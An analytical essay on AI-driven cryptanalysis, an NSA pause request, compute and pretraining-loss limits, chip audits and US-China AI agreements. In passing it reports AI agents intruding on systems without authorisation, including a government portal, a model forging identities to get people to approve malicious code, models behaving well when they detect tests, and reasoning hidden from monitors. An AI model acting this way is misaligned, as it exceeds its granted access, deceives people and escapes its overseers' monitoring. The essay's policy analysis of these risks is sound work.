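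The next day the New York Times reported that, some weeks earlier, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. OpenAI had already taken a similar step on its own, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). In mid-November its chief research officer, Mark Chen, reportedly told staff to stop using its AI on mathematics that could break codes, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

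OpenAI and Anthropic answered in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government promptly. The weaknesses did not affect the American post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping with new attacks. They planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years early. They did not announce a pause or mention a request for one.

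A separate account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), supports the report of a request. According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling the government since summer that progress was much faster than expected. They had not broken the encryption in question but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked for a pause, and it is unclear whether every company complied. On 8 December the NSA pushed back against the reports but did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

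Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise 2048-bit RSA. Outsiders still don't know which systems are weaker than previously thought, or by how much.

### Whether a pause would help

A day before the companies' statement, the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser published *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), which argues against a pause. She accepts that researchers should be careful about what they disclose and when, and she welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, but she opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a code because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and OpenAI and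 Anthropic, which endorsed her argument, also have an interest in continuing their research.

Whether a pause helps or harms security depends on how a rival would learn of a weakness. Suppose replacing a code takes 18 months from the first warning, and a rival would find the weakness by itself a year after American researchers did. The rival would then have six months to exploit it. A six-month pause before the American discovery would delay the warning and double that period to a year. If the rival could get the discovery only by stealing it, a pause would help, as long as everyone used the time to replace the code. According to VandeHei, intelligence officials' fears included theft by China.

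By December the general warning was public, so a pause could no longer delay it. The main drawback of a pause would be that researchers learned less about the replacement codes just as everyone was moving to them. That would matter because AI was already helping to find flaws in proposed codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. Matthew Green, a cryptographer whom Willison (2026) quotes, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because people were still choosing the new ones. On 30 November Anthropic also published a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, though the attack would need far more computing power than anyone can expect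 to have.

This makes Goldwasser's case stronger for codes that are still candidates than for codes in daily use. Finding a weakness in a candidate harms nobody, but finding one in a working system creates a secret that stays dangerous until the code is replaced, and some equipment has codes that can never be replaced. The NSA and the companies seem to have reached a sensible compromise on disclosure by publishing the remedy and keeping the weakness secret. A small team under the NSA is harder to defend, since few people could check its results. The NSA also breaks codes, so it has a reason to leave some weaknesses abroad unrepaired.

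### What a secret break would do to stability

A state that alone knows how to break a widely used code can read its rivals' messages and perhaps forge some of their digital signatures. The advantage lasts only while the rivals don't know about it, so the state has to act as if it hadn't broken the code. Seeing no sign of a break therefore tells a rival little about whether its code is secure. Germany kept using its Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War without realising how much of the traffic Britain could read.

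A state also can't easily prove that it hasn't broken a code. It could show a rival one failed attempt, but not that its mathematicians had no better method. It can easily prove that it has broken a code by decrypting something, but that gives the advantage away. Partial results are harder to judge. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check an attack that recovers keys within hours by running it, but experts may need to examine the exact wording of a theorem to check a claim that an attack has been made somewhat faster. Even the government that owns such a result may misjudge its value.

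Faisal reports that the NSA had spent months running its own AI tests of cryptographic standards and guarded the results closely. The agency reportedly asked American companies to pause their research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the NSA. Officials in Beijing could see this as an attempt to monopolise code-breaking, even if the request was meant only to gain time for repairs. Even the public warnings caused confusion within the United States. Segal (2026), in *What the NSA’s Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means*, recalls that Elon Musk declared older protocols insecure and the price of bitcoin fell, although the agencies had said there was no immediate and widespread threat. A foreign intelligence service, which must consider the worst case, would be at least as likely to overreact.

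Reading a rival's messages can calm a crisis if they show that the rival isn't preparing to attack. The greater risk of war comes from the side that fears it has lost its secrets. It might stop using channels it needs to control its forces, or doubt whether an order is genuine. Nuclear forces have other safeguards against attacks on their command systems, but most conventional forces have fewer. A government in this position would feel weaker without knowing whether it was, and might act before its supposed weakness grew.

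Both sides can reduce this danger without trusting each other, since either can adopt post-quantum cryptography whatever the other does. It protects its user without threatening anyone, so it passes Jervis's test of whether defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. The American standards are public, and China can use them or write its own. But post-quantum cryptography can't protect messages that a rival has already recorded, and each side may still suspect that AI has found a flaw in the new codes.

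### Whether the record of restraint still holds

Cyber operations have so far rarely caused a catastrophe, let alone a war, despite warnings of a digital Pearl Harbor that go back well over a decade. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium* notes that most developed countries' official statistics attribute no deaths to cyberattacks. Healthcare comes closest to an exception, with one study estimating that ransomware attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. No war followed the North Korean and Russian attacks of 2017, which did more than $10 billion of economic damage within about six weeks.

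The Blavatnik School attributes this record partly to the way people design dangerous systems. When Britain's air traffic control computers failed by accident in 2023, flights were severely delayed, but every plane in the air landed safely because pilots and controllers had other means of working. The most destructive operations have also required years of preparation and skilled staff, so only a few states could carry them out, and those states weighed the consequences. Defenders have also had much the same tools as attackers, and neither side has gained a lasting advantage.

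AI changes these conditions to different degrees. People can still decide to keep manual controls in aircraft and power stations. The article's main concern is access. AI reduces the cost and skill needed for a serious attack, and a terrorist group has less reason than a government to fear the consequences. AI agents have also broken into outside systems without being told to, and a victim might mistake such an intrusion for a deliberate attack by the country the agents came from.

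American officials believe that China could launch devastating attacks on infrastructure in the United States but probably wouldn't outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan. No such confrontation has tested the great powers' restraint in cyberspace, so their peacetime record is little guide to what they would do in one.

Better defence could make a crisis more dangerous. States such as China have hidden access to rivals' networks and can save it for a war. If an intruder's access lasts five years on average, the chance of losing it during a month-long crisis is only about 2 per cent. If AI helps defenders cut that average to two months, the chance rises to about 39 per cent. A government that expects to lose its access soon has more reason to use it at once, unless AI also lets it break in again quickly. The danger would be greatest in the years when each side still has hidden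 access to the other's networks but expects the other's AI to find it. In the long run defenders would be safer, because intruders would seldom have access to save.

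## Whether agreements can keep up with changing algorithms

A state can adopt safer codes by itself, but it can slow an AI race only if its rivals slow down too, and it will want proof that they have. Arms control usually needs an object that both sides can count, a way to check the count, and a penalty that deters cheating, all of which are hard to find for an algorithm.

### What an agreement could limit

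In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range missiles. Each side could use satellites to count the other's silos and watch its shipyards, so neither had to admit inspectors. If one side cheated, the other could leave the agreement and build more launchers too. Silos took so long to build that a few months of cheating gained little.

Technical progress weakened even this agreement. It set no limit on how many warheads a missile could carry, so both sides fitted several to each missile and added thousands of warheads without adding launchers. A limit on chips or computing operations has the same weakness, because better algorithms do more with the same number of either.

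Limiting algorithms directly is harder still, because inspectors have nothing to count. Examining a training method also teaches the inspector that method, whereas counting silos doesn't teach anyone how to build a missile. A laboratory can't show that it isn't using a forbidden method unless it opens nearly all its work to inspection. A threat to resume the race deters cheating only if the honest side would have time to catch up. Responding with sabotage would be quicker, but it could start the conflict that the agreement was supposed to prevent.

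Most proposals therefore limit something related to the algorithm, such as the compute used to train a model, the model's abilities, or the share of a company's chips used for research.

### How progress erodes compute thresholds

According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心 (2026), California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and impose safety duties on developers who train one. But Kaplan revealed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 had used less compute than that, including some that advanced the frontier. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if nothing restricted its research. These laws may still cover a company that has trained one larger model, but they would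 not cover a competitor that reached the same ability through smaller runs.

The table shows how quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after two years for what takes 10²⁶ operations today | Number of such models that 10²⁶ operations could then train |
|---|---|---|
| To a third | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 9 |
| To a sixteenth | 3.9 × 10²³ | 256 |

The faster rate measures catch-up progress, so it shows who else could reach today's abilities while staying under the threshold, not how far a leading company could go.

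机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations. That would offset about 25 months of progress at the slower rate and ten months at the faster one. Even the lower threshold would have missed DeepSeek's R1, which took less than half that much compute. Each reduction also brings in more small developers whose models pose no danger.

Lawmakers could make the threshold fall automatically every year, but they would have to know how fast algorithms improve. If they planned for threefold progress a year and the true rate was 16-fold, the threshold would be 28 times too high after two years. A treaty would be slower to correct than a state law. Compute thresholds are still a simple way to decide which companies to examine first, since outsiders can estimate who has enough chips for a large training run. But thresholds meant to limit what AI systems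 can do need replacing almost as soon as the parties have agreed on them.

### Limits on how well a model predicts

A limit on ability itself would not loosen as algorithms improve, because a developer with better methods would reach it sooner and then have to stop. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a limit, based on pretraining loss, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. In natural logarithms, a model that always gave the correct token a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.69.

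Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits", set in terms of loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Loss remains informative even when models are close to full marks on ordinary tests, and it can warn of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, connected the idea with the White House Accord, in which AI companies had promised to establish safety standards.

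There may be little time to agree on a limit. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities once loss on OpenAI's test data falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 by November. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as before. At that pace, it would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the earlier pace.

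Kaplan welcomed the proposal but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit, because it doesn't reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, a weakness Pachocki had also listed. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's index of general ability, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model by that index.

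A developer can also let its loss look worse and give up almost no revenue, since customers pay for the finished model and never see the loss. A low score on general tests would be harder to explain to customers.

Kaplan's most interesting objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous because a badly designed reward can train a model to chase scores. His evidence comes from four Claude models given the same round of later training. On an automated test for misbehaviour, where lower scores are better, Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest, scored 2.67. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognising tests, so it may have behaved well because it detected this one. Stronger pretraining also has a drawback, since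 OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing down their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

It would also be hard to compare companies. Anthropic's latest unreleased model has a loss of 0.225, less than a third of OpenAI's, but the two companies test on different data. Anthropic also divides text into many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover think an outside body could solve this fairly easily with a shared set of test data (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

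They are more worried about discoveries made while the limit was in force. Researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that their companies could not fully use. Anyone who stole these methods, or any company that broke the agreement, could advance quickly. If methods improved threefold a year and the limit held for two years, the first developer to abandon it would immediately gain the equivalent of nine times as much compute. Between states, such a sudden shift in power would make preventive war more likely, so an agreement could become more dangerous to end the longer it lasted.

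Larsen and colleagues would reduce this danger by also restricting research into new pretraining methods. They still favour a limit on loss, because it would gain time and give developers a standard to improve. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add scores for finished models, tests of whether those models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI research AI systems do by themselves. That combination is probably harder to defeat than any single measure, but it would be harder to write into a treaty because the parties would have to agree on how to weigh the measures when they conflict.

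### Checking how companies use their chips

*Superintelligence Strategy* and many other proposals depend on knowing what happens inside a data centre. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a way for companies to show it:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the hours it took.
2. People and AI systems sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and convert different chips into a common unit.
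3. The company publishes the share of compute that went to each purpose, and an independent auditor checks the figures.

In Larsen and Dean's example, a company spends 64 per cent of its compute on research that makes models more capable, 19 per cent on serving customers, and 4 per cent on other research, such as safety work. Companies would agree to reduce the first share. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping it at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more lasting.

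The cap has an advantage over a compute threshold because it slows the search for new algorithms as well as their use. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Parrack's figures suggest, a company that cut this research from 64 to 15 per cent of its compute would do it about half as fast. But the cap limits only the share of compute used, so a company that quadrupled its chips could do as much of this research with 16 per cent of them as it does now with 64. A company that left the agreement could also return its chips to research within days.

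Larsen and Dean admit that they can't precisely define research that makes models more capable, because much safety work also makes them more capable. Even so, disclosure would make simpler promises more believable. For example, on 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, according to 机器之心. With an audited record of chip use, a competitor could check whether the chips had gone to other work.

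In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has started to publish figures on how it divides its compute, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well its staff oversee AI agents. These figures are the company's own claims until someone else checks them.

### Outside evaluators and the problem of secrets

In September, leading AI companies promised outside evaluators the access Amodei had proposed, and Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organizations. The evaluators could examine unreleased models, which limits on public products would not cover. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings.

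Secrecy limits what evaluators can publish. METR could say which conclusions in its assessment depended on evidence that Anthropic had removed, but it could not publish that evidence. Anthropic said the evidence could have sped up other developers. This is a legitimate reason to withhold it, since publishing a method would spread it to the rivals that an agreement was supposed to slow. But readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on METR's judgement, which China's government has no particular reason to trust.

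An evaluator from a rival state would be more convincing to that state but much less welcome to the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, faces a milder form of this problem, because its inspectors can weigh uranium without seeing a bomb design. Someone inspecting an AI company may have to read its code to know whether it is keeping its promises. A neutral body could hire people whom both governments trusted, but they would still gain valuable knowledge on each visit.

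### Chips that record their own work

Hardware might provide evidence without revealing secrets. A tamper-resistant part of each chip could keep a signed record of its work and regularly store a digital fingerprint of the model in training. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the model, but the owner couldn't later substitute a different model because its fingerprint wouldn't match. Inspectors would choose a few intervals at random, and the owner would repeat that training under supervision to show that it produced the recorded result. If 5 per cent of the records were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

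The chips now in data centres were not designed to satisfy a hostile government, so the parties would have to modify or replace millions of them. Both parties would also have to trust the chipmaker. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its H20 chip, but Nvidia denied building any. A record of a chip's calculations also doesn't establish what they were for.

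Algorithmic progress makes unrecorded chips a growing problem. Suppose 5 per cent of a state's chips are unrecorded. If methods improved threefold a year, after 33 months those chips alone could do what all the state's chips could do at the start. If methods improved 16-fold a year, this would take 13 months. A system that records nearly every chip would therefore give good evidence for a few years at most, unless its coverage kept improving. Audits of companies' compute have the same weakness.

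### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China do not yet have an agreement that limits AI development, so they use none of these methods to check on each other. They have only a short series of statements.

The earliest is the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, which appeared in the White House's account of President Biden's meeting with Xi in Lima. It set out a principle but included no inspections or penalties.

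During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. China published nearly the same text (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026), but the American version uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for all AI, where the Chinese version uses "AI". Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would tell the other.

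Both governments had recent incidents involving AI agents to discuss. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. In August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created false identities during a British security test and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes these incidents and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic as the background to the summit. The timing suggests that the incidents could have prompted the channel, and before the summit American officials had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. But neither government has said that the incidents were the reason for the channel.

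Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives only Bessent's account. He described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" at one point and major military operations at another. The difference matters because air defences and computer networks make many small decisions too fast for people to approve.

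| Commitment | Where it appears | What a rival can check |
|---|---|---|
| People control decisions to use nuclear weapons (2024) | The White House's account of the meeting | Nothing directly |
| Regular dialogue on AI (September 2026) | Both governments' published lists | Whether the other side attends |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | Both governments' published lists | Whether the other side answers, but not what it fails to report |
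| People take part in major military decisions (November 2026) | Bessent's remarks to CNBC | Nothing directly |

A promise to keep humans involved is particularly hard to verify. A missile looks the same in flight whether a person or a program ordered the launch, and no armed force will let a rival watch its commanders at work. But governments have their own reason to keep the promise, since few leaders want software to start a war without their approval.

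### Whether talks can restrain development

The American government has ruled out turning the dialogue into a system of control. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had earlier dismissed fears of human extinction from AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Bessent said in November that American laboratories must keep their lead, which he called the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government with these views may agree to exchange warnings, but it has little reason to accept limits on its own companies.

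Xi has taken a more cooperative tone. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he told Trump the two countries could continue their dialogue and guard together against misuse of AI, and that he said the technology must develop under human control. But Chinese state media had attacked Amodei's call for a slower pace as fearmongering meant to help the United States, and guarding against misuse doesn't commit China to slowing down.

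The case for confidence-building measures, which reduce the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's strength, is stronger. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, want the two governments to get used to talking before a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that although the September summit produced no breakthrough, analysts valued it for its working groups, which could keep disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

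Two Cold War arrangements stayed useful as weapons improved, although neither reduced the number of weapons. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1972 they agreed on rules to prevent dangerous manoeuvres between their ships, and their navies met every year to discuss violations. An AI incident channel would also stay useful as algorithms improve, because governments would not have to revise it as they would a compute threshold.

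Talks on easier subjects may also help governments negotiate harder ones. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, suggested that progress on farm trade could build trust, while AI and chip controls remained contentious. But governments might accept easy agreements in place of difficult ones while their companies keep developing AI at full speed.

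A channel is also useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the American defence secretary. If an AI agent broke into a rival's network, a message saying that nobody had ordered the break-in would prove little, since a government behind a deliberate attack would say the same. The two sides would need to agree beforehand on what evidence, such as the agent's logs, should accompany the message, and how soon the other side could expect it.
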